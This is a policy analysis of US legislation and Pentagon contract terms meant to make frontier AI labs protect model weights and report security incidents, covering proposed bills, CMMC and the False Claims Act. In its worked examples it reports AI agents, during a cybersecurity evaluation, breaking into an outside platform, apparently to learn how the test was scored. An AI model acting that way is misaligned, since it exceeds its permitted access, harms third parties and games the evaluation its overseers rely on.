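Some of the list is too broad to work as written. Foreign hackers probe leading labs all the time, and the bill would require a lab to report their "attempts" within 72 hours, however minor. A lab that took this literally could flood the Pentagon with notices of phishing emails. The bill does require guidance, with examples, on what counts as reportable. But the guidance could come as late as 90 days after enactment, while new contracts would need the clause after 30 days, so the first labs to sign might have to guess what to report.

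The initial report would go to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. It would have to describe, as far as the lab knew, what happened and how, whether anyone had taken or altered weights, code or safety systems, how the incident might affect military operations, and what the lab had done about it. The Secretary would then pass it to six named recipients, including the contracting officer, the NSA's AI Security Center and the head of Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defense command. Within seven days of receiving a report, he would also have to notify the Armed Services Committees of both chambers. (The drafters attached this last deadline to the wrong subsection, the one on guidance, which a later version would need to fix.)

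S. 4656 has a much fuller reporting requirement than anything in Section 1513, but it doesn't require labs to protect their systems. A lab with poor defenses would comply fully by reporting every break-in promptly. Reporting still helps security, because the Pentagon can stop using a compromised model, and labs have a reason to prevent break-ins if they expect to explain each one to Congress. Reporting works only if the lab notices the theft, however. A lab with weak monitoring has less to report and could look safer than a more careful rival.

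The bill's clause would apply to a company only if it develops or provides a "frontier" model for the Pentagon, and a model would count as frontier only if the Secretary designates it. The bill sets no date for the first designations. Once a company is covered, the clause would extend to incidents involving any AI model it develops, trains, hosts or provides, whether or not the Pentagon uses that model. This would close the gap that Section 1513 leaves for unreleased models.

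Labs with existing agreements would get the clause within 90 days of enactment. If the agreement is an other transaction (OT), the Pentagon would normally need the lab's consent to add the clause, and the lab could ask for something in return. The bill sets no penalty for late or missing reports, so the government would have to rely on its ordinary contract remedies.

### A certificate every 90 days

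The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, a bill from Senators Banks (R-Indiana) and Gillibrand (D-New York), would direct the Pentagon to issue reporting rules within 180 days for its large AI contractors. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes it as a way to use military purchasing power to enforce safety standards before Congress passes broader AI rules.

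The bill applies to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. In 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, but it doesn't have to spend the full amount. If the threshold counts the ceiling of an agreement, all four deals meet it. If it counts money the Pentagon has spent, the military could be using a lab's model widely for some time before the duty began. A company that sells its model cheaply to win government users might never reach the threshold.

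Companies over the threshold would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices and failures, including their policies and protective measures, who has access to model weights and training, suspected incidents, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery. They would have seven days to report material weaknesses or worrying model behavior, starting when they discovered that the problem was material.

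The regular certificate is probably the most useful part of the bill. A duty to report a theft depends on someone discovering it, but the certificate makes an executive look at the company's security and sign a statement about it four times a year. The Justice Department might also have a case under the False Claims Act if a lab certified that only 50 people could reach its weights when it knew the number was 500, and the Pentagon kept paying because of that statement. A lab that merely forgot to file an incident report would be harder to sue.

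A certificate that a company's own lawyers write can also become a routine. Vincent's account of the bill describes no outside inspection, and the people who sign will usually depend on what the security team tells them. Defense contractors have a long record on keeping such promises, and it is not encouraging enough to take new ones on trust.

The drafters were thinking mainly about spies. Banks told Vincent that adversaries were trying to "exploit any weak link", and that the bill would give the Pentagon the visibility to stop insider threats. Fox reports that Banks singled out Chinese nationals working in American AI labs. A customer can reasonably want a list of who can reach the weights, but many people on it will have done nothing wrong. Treating nationality as the warning sign would cast suspicion on a large part of the workforce and miss an American employee who needs money.

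### Jackson's voluntary guidance

Jackson, a Texas Republican, drafted an amendment to the House version of the fiscal year 2027 defense authorization act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It would have the Pentagon issue guidance within 180 days to help AI contractors reduce the risk of insider threats and espionage. Within a year the Pentagon would also have to assess those risks and revise the guidance.

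The guidance would identify the jobs, models and systems that need extra protection, and cover staff vetting, access controls, auditing and the detection of unusual activity. This is the most detailed treatment of lab insiders in the four texts. The guidance would apply to any contractor that develops, maintains or operates AI for the Pentagon and has access to the relevant systems, with no minimum contract value. However, the amendment expressly does not require contractors to adopt any of the measures.

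Voluntary guidance has advantages. Nobody has much experience vetting an AI lab's staff, and a rule written in six months could lock bad ideas into contracts. Labs might also speak more freely to officials who cannot punish them. The amendment doesn't stop a contracting officer from requesting one of the guidance's measures in a particular purchase, and Tillipman's account of how optional features turn into requirements suggests some would.

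The timetable is the weaker part. The Pentagon would report the results to Congress by July 1, 2028, and could recommend new legal powers then. If Congress waited for that report before acting, no binding rule on insiders would exist until about 2029, and labs forecast that AI will be doing much of their research before then.

### The defense bill for fiscal year 2027

Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, so it is the obvious bill to carry any of these proposals. Passing the 2027 bill has been unusually difficult. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on June 4, 2026, MeriTalk reported, and the Senate committee sent its own bill, S. 4784, to the full Senate on June 15. Senate Democrats blocked it in July because of the war in Iran, and a week later the House passed its version by only 216 to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending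 Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification measure before sending the bill to the Senate.

In mid-October, the House-passed bill and the Senate committee's version were still separate texts. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, compares the two. In early December, lawmakers were still negotiating what to include, so the fiscal 2027 act does not yet contain any duties for AI contractors, and a compromise text could add duties or drop proposed ones.

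In May a House subcommittee draft proposed a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Pentagon. Incidents would include cases where an AI system causes unintended harm, could foreseeably do so, or operates outside approved limits. Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026) found it unclear who would have to report. But the draft would give service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors a protected channel for reporting.

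That channel would complement the bills from Gillibrand and Banks, which depend on the company to report on itself. An engineer who thinks her employer is hiding a theft could use it to report the theft herself. The protection is limited, however, because it bars adverse contract action against a person who reports in good faith only "on the basis of that report alone". The government could still act on whatever an investigation of the report finds. Wiley, which represents contractors, also warned that broad reporting could make companies reluctant to show the Pentagon models that are still in development. This matters for frontier labs because early access is one of the things the government most wants from them.

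The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its defense bill lists security standards for AI agents across the Pentagon, a central store of incident reports for autonomous weapons and military AI, and grants to help small firms pay for CMMC certification. The summary's list of cyber and AI provisions does not include a duty for AI labs to report stolen weights or suspected insiders. Banks's insider reporting language could still be in one of the drafts, since Fox describes it as part of the defense bill and a summary can leave out smaller provisions. The summary discusses AI security only for the Pentagon's own use of AI and does not address how labs protect their models.

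Two section titles in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) are closer to regulation by contract. One concerns reporting on other transaction agreements, and the other the transparency of foreign influence on defense contractors. Neither is about AI in particular, but more reporting on these agreements could help Congress learn what each lab has agreed to.

### Two incidents under the four texts

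To see how the four texts differ in concrete cases, suppose all of them are in force, the Pentagon has finished the Section 1513 framework, and the lab has a Pentagon agreement worth more than $100 million for a model the Secretary has designated as frontier.

In the first case, someone steals the weights of a model from a training cluster that does no government work. The second case actually happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mostly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

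| | Weights stolen from a commercial training cluster | The Hugging Face break-in | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | The lab reports if the Pentagon bought that model, or if the thief also took components of one it bought. The framework sets the deadline and the recipient. | Probably no report, because nobody stole or tampered with AI that the Pentagon bought. | Depends on the framework. |
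| S. 4656 | The lab reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering within 72 hours of discovery. | OpenAI reports to the same official within 7 days, or within 72 hours on a stricter reading. | Six named recipients in the military and the NSA, then the Armed Services Committees within 7 days. |
| Banks and Gillibrand bill | The lab reports to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovery. | OpenAI reports to the Pentagon within 7 days of discovering that the behavior is material. | Depends on the Pentagon's rules. |
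| Jackson amendment | No duty to report. | No duty to report. | Nobody. Congress gets a general report on insider risks by July 2028. |

In the theft case, whether Section 1513 applies depends on which model was stolen, and the cluster's location matters very little. If soldiers use the model, the lab should have protected its weights to the framework's standard, even on a cluster that has never run a government job. If the model is still in development, Section 1513 may not apply at all, though a foreign intelligence service would rather have that model. S. 4656 covers this case better because, once the company has signed, its clause applies to the company rather than to particular models.

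The Banks and Gillibrand bill probably has the same result, since its rules are meant to protect the Pentagon from risks created by a contractor's security practices in general. A lab could argue that a cluster with no military work poses no such risk. That argument is weak when the cluster holds a model that could help an enemy attack military networks, but the Pentagon's regulations should settle the question in advance.

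The break-in is harder to classify because the lab was the source of the attack, and drafters of security rules usually picture the contractor as the victim. Under S. 4656 the natural category is worrying model behavior, which covers unauthorized autonomous action and evasion of safeguards and allows seven days. But the 72-hour category for weights includes a model autonomously trying to gain unauthorized access to systems that contain model weights, and Hugging Face's business is storing them. OpenAI would have had three days if "such model weights" means those of any AI model, which is the likelier reading grammatically, or a week if it means the lab's own weights, which is probably what the drafters had in mind.

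Another weakness of the behavior category is that it applies only to behavior the lab had not already disclosed to the Pentagon. This makes sense for known quirks, which don't need repeated reports. But a lab could tell the Pentagon once, in general terms, that its agents sometimes exceed their instructions during tests, and then argue that an actual break-in was an example of something already disclosed. Guidance could prevent this by treating any effect on an outside party's systems as a new incident.

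Under either bill, the Pentagon would have learned about the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI is a supplier, and it would have wanted to know whether the same models were safe to use on military networks. Hugging Face is not among the recipients of reports under S. 4656. The Secretary could share a report with other federal agencies, and would have to protect the lab's trade secrets and details of its vulnerabilities, but the bill doesn't require anyone to warn the company that the agents had attacked. Hugging Face would have to rely on its own monitoring, a voluntary warning from OpenAI, or some other law.

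## Do contractors obey the security clauses they sign?

Defense contractors have worked under cybersecurity clauses for about a decade, and their record is the closest available test of whether contract terms produce security. Many firms signed the clauses but did not comply, and for years the Pentagon had no routine way to find out.

### A duty that nobody checked

In November 2010 President Obama told agencies to replace their many labels for sensitive but unclassified material with a single one, controlled unclassified information (CUI). It covers things like technical drawings of military equipment. The Pentagon wrote a clause into its contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, under which a company that holds CUI must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements, and report cyber incidents.

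The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) that the Pentagon has required the 110 measures since 2016. Companies had until the end of 2017 to put them in place. Most are ordinary precautions, such as asking for a second proof of identity at login, limiting who can open which files and installing security updates.

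By signing the contract, a company promised to take the required security measures, and the Pentagon mostly relied on that promise. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported in 2019 that the military services and defense agencies had no process for verifying that contractors used the measures.

The Pentagon's inspector general audited how contractors protect controlled unclassified information on their own networks, at the request of the Secretary of Defense. Contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a notice from a defense industry association. The auditors selected 26 companies with contracts worth at least $1 million but could evaluate only nine, and they found deficiencies at those nine. The deficiencies included weak passwords, missing second-factor logins,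 unfixed vulnerabilities and poor records of past incidents, according to DoD OIG's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019).

Nine companies are too few to estimate an industry-wide failure rate, but these were basic measures the companies had already promised to take. A separate inspector general audit, also covered by Inside Defense, found that contractors doing military research and technology development were failing to protect CUI too. Those firms are probably a better guide to AI labs than parts manufacturers are.

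The Pentagon next had companies grade themselves and let its purchasing officials see the scores. Under an interim rule that took effect in November 2020, contractors handling CUI had to post a score showing how well they met the 110 requirements. Scores run from 110 down to minus 203, because contractors lose several points for failing an important requirement.

The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the Pentagon's outside assessors, found that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside reviews that followed. One problem with self-grading, it noted, is that IT staff who report a gap to their bosses may be reporting their own shortcomings. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm CyberSheath, only two-thirds of the contractors that had submitted scores that year were very or extremely confident that the scores were accurate, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).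 CyberSheath and the Cyber AB both have an interest in more checking, but a company has little reason to tell a surveyor that it doubts its own score.

### How CMMC added a check, then lost it

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, Congress told the Pentagon to build a consistent cybersecurity framework for its contractors. The Pentagon responded by launching the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020. Its basic requirements were mostly ones contractors already had. The main change was that the original plan, which had five levels, required an outside assessment of every contractor's compliance.

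Companies objected to the complexity and above all to the price. Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the defense industry, and many of them worried about paying for assessments. In November 2021 the Pentagon cut the program to three levels:

- Level 1 covers routine contract information. The company checks itself every year against 15 requirements.
- Level 2 covers CUI and the 110 requirements. Some companies check themselves, but those with defense-related CUI need a certificate from an accredited assessment firm every three years.
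- Level 3 covers the most critical CUI and adds 24 requirements meant to stop advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers, usually working for a state, who stay inside a network for a long time. The Pentagon's own assessment center does the checking.

Writing the narrower version into regulations took another four years. According to the Federal Register (2025), the program rule was proposed in December 2023 and became final in October 2024. A separate rule for the contract terms was proposed in August 2024 and drew comments from 97 respondents. The contract rule took effect on November 10, 2025.

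The Pentagon planned to phase in CMMC over three years. In the first year it would mostly ask for self-assessments, and outside certification would begin in November 2026.

The Pentagon's CMMC program had too few assessors to check contractors' compliance. GAO counted 92 authorized assessment firms in December 2025, while about 80,000 contractors needed to meet Level 2 of the program, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (2026). That is nearly 900 contractors per firm, although not all of them would have needed an outside certificate. Pentagon officials told GAO they had not planned for a shortage because it was outside their control, and that they could issue waivers. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose.

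The Pentagon was also short of trained buyers. Its program office thought that about 113,000 purchasing staff should take an introductory CMMC course within a year of the launch, but by September 2025, 267 had finished it.

A 2025 inspector general audit concluded that the Pentagon had not effectively carried out its procedures for confirming the eligibility of firms that assess contractors' cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026). DoD OIG (2025) recommended that the accreditation body check employment records to verify that the certified assessors a firm listed actually worked there.

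On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended outside certification four months before it was due to begin. The War Department (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, said that compliance costs were driving small businesses away and that there were too few assessors to meet the deadline. A Small Business Administration estimate, cited by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), put the cost of certification for a small firm as high as $593,800. The Pentagon's highest estimate in 2021 was $117,768, but that covered only the assessment, and the later figure may include more of the preparation.

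According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), officials also had to take Level 3 out of solicitations. A shortage of private assessors doesn't explain this as well, because Level 3 applies to select contracts and government staff do the assessments. It was also the only level designed with state hackers in mind.

The security requirements and self-assessments remain in force. The Department of War promises "select government-led assessments" during the pause on its *About CMMC* page. A task force is reviewing the program, and contractors sent the Pentagon more than 1,100 responses. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half supported the pause, which is unsurprising because these companies would have paid for the certificates. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI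 offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

The pause comes at an awkward time for AI, because Section 1513 tells the Pentagon to build its AI security framework on existing programs, including CMMC. The law firm Freshfields predicted in *AI Supply Chain and Security* that CMMC was unlikely to be abandoned and would be extended to AI. That may still prove right, since CMMC has not been repealed. But if the Pentagon extended CMMC to labs in its present form, the labs would assess their own compliance.

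### What a broken promise costs

A company loses its contract or gets a poor performance rating over a security failure only if an official knows about the failure and wants to act on it. That official usually also wants the product delivered on time.

The False Claims Act lets someone outside the purchasing office start a case. A private person, often an employee, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. The company can owe triple damages plus a penalty for each false claim. It can be liable for reckless disregard for the truth, even if it didn't lie deliberately. The government doesn't have to show that anyone stole data.

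Borgia and Lewis (2026) warn contractors in *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* that this liability continues during the pause. Self-assessment may even make a case easier to prove. Companies must now mark each requirement as met or not met in a Pentagon database that keeps the answers for six years, according to the consultancy BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* (2026).

The Justice Department announced several cybersecurity settlements with defense contractors in 2025. In March, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company working for the Army and Air Force, agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had given itself a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired found that the score was actually minus 142. MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena.

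In May, Raytheon, its parent company RTX and Nightwing, which had bought the business involved, agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle government allegations that Raytheon had used an internal system that did not meet security requirements for work on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts between 2015 and 2021. A former director of engineering brought the case.

In the third case, Georgia Tech Research Corporation agreed in September to pay $875,000 over allegations that a cybersecurity lab at the university had gone without antivirus software while doing Pentagon work. The government also alleged that Georgia Tech had submitted a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that didn't exist. The whistleblowers were former members of the university's cybersecurity team.

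Insiders started all three cases, which is encouraging for AI security because frontier labs employ many people who understand security and some who worry about it a lot. But if a lab never promised the government that it would protect its weights, its engineers can't sue over its failure to do so.

The settlement amounts are less encouraging. RTX's share of $8.4 million was trivial next to its 2024 sales of about $80 billion, though the money would hurt a small firm like MORSECORP. The Cyber AB argues that self-attestation to the Pentagon has failed even with the False Claims Act behind it. The Cyber AB has an interest in this argument, because it would lose its main function if the Pentagon gave up on outside assessors, but the inspector general had reached a similar view of contractors' compliance before CMMC existed.

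### Who could check a lab against state hackers?

If the Pentagon finished its AI framework and required the strictest protections for a lab's best model, someone would have to judge whether the lab could keep out hackers working for a capable state.

The CMMC assessment firms are not an obvious choice for assessing frontier AI developers. About 80 percent of the firms are small businesses, and their job is to compare a company's practices with a fixed list. That comparison catches missing antivirus software, but it is much less useful for judging whether a foreign intelligence service could recruit a researcher with access to the model weights or break in through a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

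CMMC also still uses the second revision of SP 800-171, from 2020, although NIST published a third in May 2024. Officials at the accreditation body and its training arm told GAO that updating the training and exams could take up to a year after new rules were final. SC Media reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants CMMC to rely less on assessments that capture a single moment. A lab's systems change constantly, and it would go through several generations of models before a three-year certificate expired.

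Government inspectors are a better fit for frontier labs than for the rest of the defense industry because there are only a handful of labs. The Cyber AB considers a government inspection force infeasible at the scale CMMC requires, and it is probably right, since CMMC covers tens of thousands of contractors. For labs, the harder problem would be finding inspectors who know both how state hackers work and how a lab trains a model.

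The NSA has the best claim to expertise in attacking networks. It already offers defense contractors free security services, including automated tests that imitate an attacker inside their networks. More than 500 contractors were using those tests in August 2025. A serious review of a lab would need to go much further, with skilled people trying to steal a model over weeks or months. Labs might well object to letting a spy agency into their research systems, and would have good reason to, because the NSA would learn a lot about their unreleased work. The contract could limit what the testers may copy and whom they may tell.

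### When the buyer needs the supplier

Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's purchasing chief, defended the July suspension by saying it would keep companies from being forced out of the market "at a time when we need them most". Although the Pentagon has an enormous budget and most of these firms are small, it relaxed its checks because it could not risk losing too many of them.

Each frontier lab is in a stronger position than an ordinary defense contractor. Only a few companies can supply the most capable models, and replacing one of them on a classified network takes time. Complaints about cost helped stop CMMC, but they wouldn't be very convincing from a lab, to which $593,800 is a small sum. Labs would complain about delay instead, and Hegseth's department has already made speed its priority.

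The Pentagon has shown it will cut off a lab, as it did with Anthropic. But that dispute was about how the military could use the model, which commanders care about every day. Poor protection of the weights doesn't make the model work worse for its users, so a program manager has little reason to jeopardize the contract over it.

This dependence can also weaken the legal threat. A False Claims Act case requires the broken requirement to be material. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government pays a claim in full while knowing that the company broke a requirement, this is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. So if the Pentagon learned that a lab's security fell short of its agreement and kept paying because soldiers needed the model, it would give the lab a good defense. To avoid this, officials could put the shortfall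 in writing, set a deadline for fixing it and hold back part of the payment until the lab does.

### Do the same remedies apply to OT agreements?

Some contractors obey the security clauses they sign. The False Claims Act covers any request for federal money, "whether under a contract or otherwise", so a lab that lies to get paid under an other transaction (OT) agreement risks the same damages as one that lies under a procurement contract. Whistleblowers can also sue.

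An other transaction (OT) agreement includes the government's usual right to end the contract, the duty to record a performance rating and the cybersecurity clause only if the two sides write them in. Even when included, the cybersecurity clause does little to protect model weights.

A Pentagon negotiator who wants an enforceable security term in an OT therefore needs the lab to promise specific protections, state regularly that it is providing them, and accept that payment depends on those statements being true. The agreement should also give the Pentagon a right to inspect, since otherwise it will be relying on the lab's employees to report violations. These are all ordinary requests, but a lab's lawyers can trade each one against price or speed.

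### Is a slow check better than none?

Supporters of CMMC can argue that it was working when the Pentagon stopped it. The Cyber AB says about 2,000 contractors have obtained Level 2 certificates since early 2025, and it expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028. Outside assessors checked whether these contractors met requirements that others only promised to meet. The Cyber AB also argues that small companies can meet the requirements, since most assessment firms are small businesses that had to pass the same test.

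This is a fair reply, but 2,000 is a small fraction of 80,000, and the number of certificates doesn't show whether certified companies lose less data. The older, unchecked clause was also useful, because it gave the Justice Department a legal basis for its cases, and the incident reports helped prompt the audit that exposed the problem.

But an unchecked promise can also mislead the buyer. For a year and a half before the consultant's review, anyone at the Pentagon who looked up MORSECORP would have seen a nearly perfect score. An official who saw no score might have asked more questions. With an AI lab, similar false confidence could lead the Pentagon to put a model on sensitive networks after someone had already stolen its weights.

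Checking a lab's security doesn't have to take as long as CMMC has. Much of CMMC's delay came from writing rules for a huge and varied industry and creating a new profession of assessors. The Pentagon deals with only a few frontier labs, so it could write an inspection into its next agreement with each one and send a government team, without waiting for the task force to decide what small manufacturers should pay.

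## Which AI developers do contract terms reach?

Two announcements cover most of what is public about which AI developers sell to the Pentagon. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced agreements with four labs, worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). On May 1, 2026, the War Department's press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed eight companies that would run their AI on classified networks.

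| Developer | July 2025 agreement | May 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes, as part of SpaceX |
| Anthropic | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA, Reflection | No | Yes |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | No | Yes |
| Meta, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab | No | No |
| Mistral (France); DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba (China) | No | No |

A company in the last two rows could still have a smaller federal deal, or supply the government through another company. Anthropic is missing from the 2026 list because of its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

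Of the eight companies, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter mainly because they run the computers. Reflection is a newer startup backed by NVIDIA, according to Breaking Defense (2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had deliberately signed up open-source developers, proprietary labs and infrastructure companies because relying on one partner was irresponsible. Having several suppliers should help officials who want strict security terms, because they can buy from another lab if one refuses a term. The lab that refused, however, then has no federal security terms.

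Some developers without government contracts have no reason to seek them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, which doesn't prioritize selling to businesses or even releasing its AI. If it succeeds, it will have extremely valuable weights but no customers whose contracts could require it to secure them.

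Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, publish the weights for anyone to download. An agency or a defense contractor can use such a model without signing anything with the developer, so there is no contract in which to require security measures. Published weights no longer need protection from theft, but someone could still poison the training data or steal a stronger model that the developer hasn't released. The Pentagon can refuse to use a model it distrusts, but without a contract it can't require the developer to improve its security.

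### Which assets does a contract cover?

A lab can sign a government contract whose security terms don't cover its most valuable files. For example, the Pentagon might run an OpenAI model on a classified network. The Pentagon rates cloud systems by "Impact Level" and requires Level 6 for classified data, or Level 7 for the most sensitive material. These requirements protect the government's data and the systems where it runs the model. But OpenAI also keeps the same weights on its commercial servers, where neither requirement applies. The lab's next model, which Section 1513 may not cover, is even more exposed because researchers need constant access to it.

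Existing defense rules on supply chain risk have a similar limit. One standard clause requires contractors to reduce that risk in what they supply to the government, but it applies only to work under covered defense contracts, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Another firm, Willkie Farr & Gallagher, takes the same view of the underlying statute in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026). It says the statute covers products and services bound for the Pentagon, although Defense Secretary Hegseth had claimed wider power.

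The lab agreements seem to be mostly about using AI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing. The four labs agreed to build prototypes, give the Pentagon access to their best models, brief officials on where AI is heading and forecast the risks of future models. The article doesn't mention any duty for the labs to protect their own model weights, but one could exist because the government blacked out much of the text.

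A February 2026 amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff. Engineers who work on classified networks need security clearances, but OpenAI's in-house researchers, who can access the weights of its next model, don't need them for their research.

Nothing stops the Pentagon from writing a broader clause that covers every model a lab trains above some size, the clusters where it trains them and everyone with access. S. 4656 takes roughly this approach to incident reports. Brundage and colleagues argue for this wider scope in audits. They say that judging one system in isolation gives a false picture of a company's risk, since a model can cause harm without being released and one person can carry weights out of a data center on a USB stick.

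The Pentagon has a reason to set security terms for models that labs have not yet released. The labs promised it access to their best models, so the model in training today is probably the one soldiers will use in a few months. If someone tampers with it during training, the Pentagon will receive the damaged version. A lab would have a stronger case for objecting to terms that cover models it never intends to sell.

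### How much is the business worth to a lab?

The 2025 agreements run for two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025). Each is therefore worth at most about $100 million a year, and the Pentagon doesn't have to spend that much.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times its revenue a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). At the end of November its annualized revenue was about $50 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). The Pentagon agreement would be about 0.2 percent of that annual figure. By contrast, W. T. Parker, the British electrical contractor, stood to lose over 65 percent of its business.

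A contract of that size can't pay for much security. If a new rule delayed a release and cost OpenAI 1 percent of its annual sales, the company would lose about $500 million, five times the most the contract could bring in that year. A lab that weighed only the contract's revenue against that loss would reject the rule.

Anthropic's finances support the same conclusion. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* reports that the company's annualized revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion by about June, a period that includes its break with the Pentagon. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing with investors, reports that it had $131 billion on hand by October. Nobody can say how much faster Anthropic would have grown without the dispute, but losing the contract clearly did not cripple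 it.

These figures understate what the government can offer. The 2025 ceilings may be far below what labs earn from later work, and the May 2026 release gives no values. The Pentagon's AI portal had 1.3 million users within five months, and ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there in August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Labs are competing early for a very large customer. That helps explain why technology companies were pitching safety ideas to the White House that summer to keep getting federal contracts, according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026).

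A lab can also lose much more from government action than it earns from government contracts. Anthropic said the government's actions against it could cost it billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. This is partly because many of a lab's private customers also sell to the government. Figma, which makes design software, uses Claude in products it sells to federal agencies. It warned investors that a ban on Anthropic could hurt those sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026).

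So the threat of exclusion is much stronger than the promise of payment, but it is a clumsy way to negotiate details such as who may access which files. Officials are unlikely to threaten a lab's whole business because it is late in adding a second approval for access to model weights, and a lab that knows this can give up the contract or ignore the term.

Contract terms also put more pressure on some companies than on others. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, launches military satellites and has far more federal business at stake than one AI agreement. Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud services to the government. A startup like Reflection may need a Pentagon contract to win over other customers. Strict terms would probably work best on these companies and worst on a lab like OpenAI, though a foreign intelligence service would probably want OpenAI's weights more than Reflection's.

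### Can terms travel through cloud companies and integrators?

The military often gets a lab's model from another company. Claude reached classified networks through a partnership with Palantir, the defense software company. In its 2025 announcement, CDAO also described military commands getting access to commercial models through an Army system run by the company Ask Sage, and through the Pentagon's own data platforms, which have models built in.

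An integrator is a company that assembles other firms' products into a system for the government. A flow-down clause in its contract can pass security duties on to the AI lab whose model it uses. Tillipman expects these clauses to extend duties such as incident reporting, cooperation with audits and separate storage of government data to reseller agreements and even to the terms for buying access to a model over the internet.

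Even without such a clause, an integrator that has to certify its own security will want a written assurance from the lab. The False Claims Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes another company to submit a false claim, so a lab that lied about its security to an integrator could owe the government damages even without a government contract.

But the integrator will ask only about what it has to certify. If its government contract covers only government data and the government's copy of the model, it doesn't need to ask who can enter the lab's training cluster. Many integrators also couldn't insist on an answer. A company like Figma is one of a lab's many customers, and if the lab refuses its terms, Figma can accept the standard agreement or look for another model.

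Cloud companies are in a much better position to pass on security terms, because a lab that rents their computers depends on them to control who enters the building and who runs the network. A federal clause could require any cloud company that sells to the Pentagon to protect all the model weights it stores, including those of private customers. This would go well beyond the current supply chain clause, and the cloud companies would oppose it. But it could protect the models of a lab that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, if the lab trained them on rented servers.

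A cloud company still can't do much about the lab's own staff, because the lab decides who gets a password and a researcher with a valid one looks like any other user. The clause also wouldn't reach a lab that runs its own data center.

### Would security spread the way accessibility did?

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. It does not bind software companies that sell only to private customers, but Tillipman credits it with changing the products those customers get. Vendors that wanted federal business had to document how well their products met the standard, and other public bodies and large companies began asking for the same document. Vendors then found it cheaper to build accessibility into one product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions.

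In Section 1513, Congress has again told an agency to set a standard for what it buys. If the rest of the process followed, labs would document their security for the Pentagon, and banks and hospitals would ask to see the documents. A lab that had never wanted a defense contract would then have to match its rivals.

Security is much harder for a customer to check than accessibility. A blind employee can usually tell within minutes whether a new program works with her screen reader, and she can complain to the agency that bought it. A bank that uses a lab's model can't tell whether the lab guards the weights well, because stealing a copy doesn't change how the model answers questions, and sometimes the lab doesn't know about the theft either.

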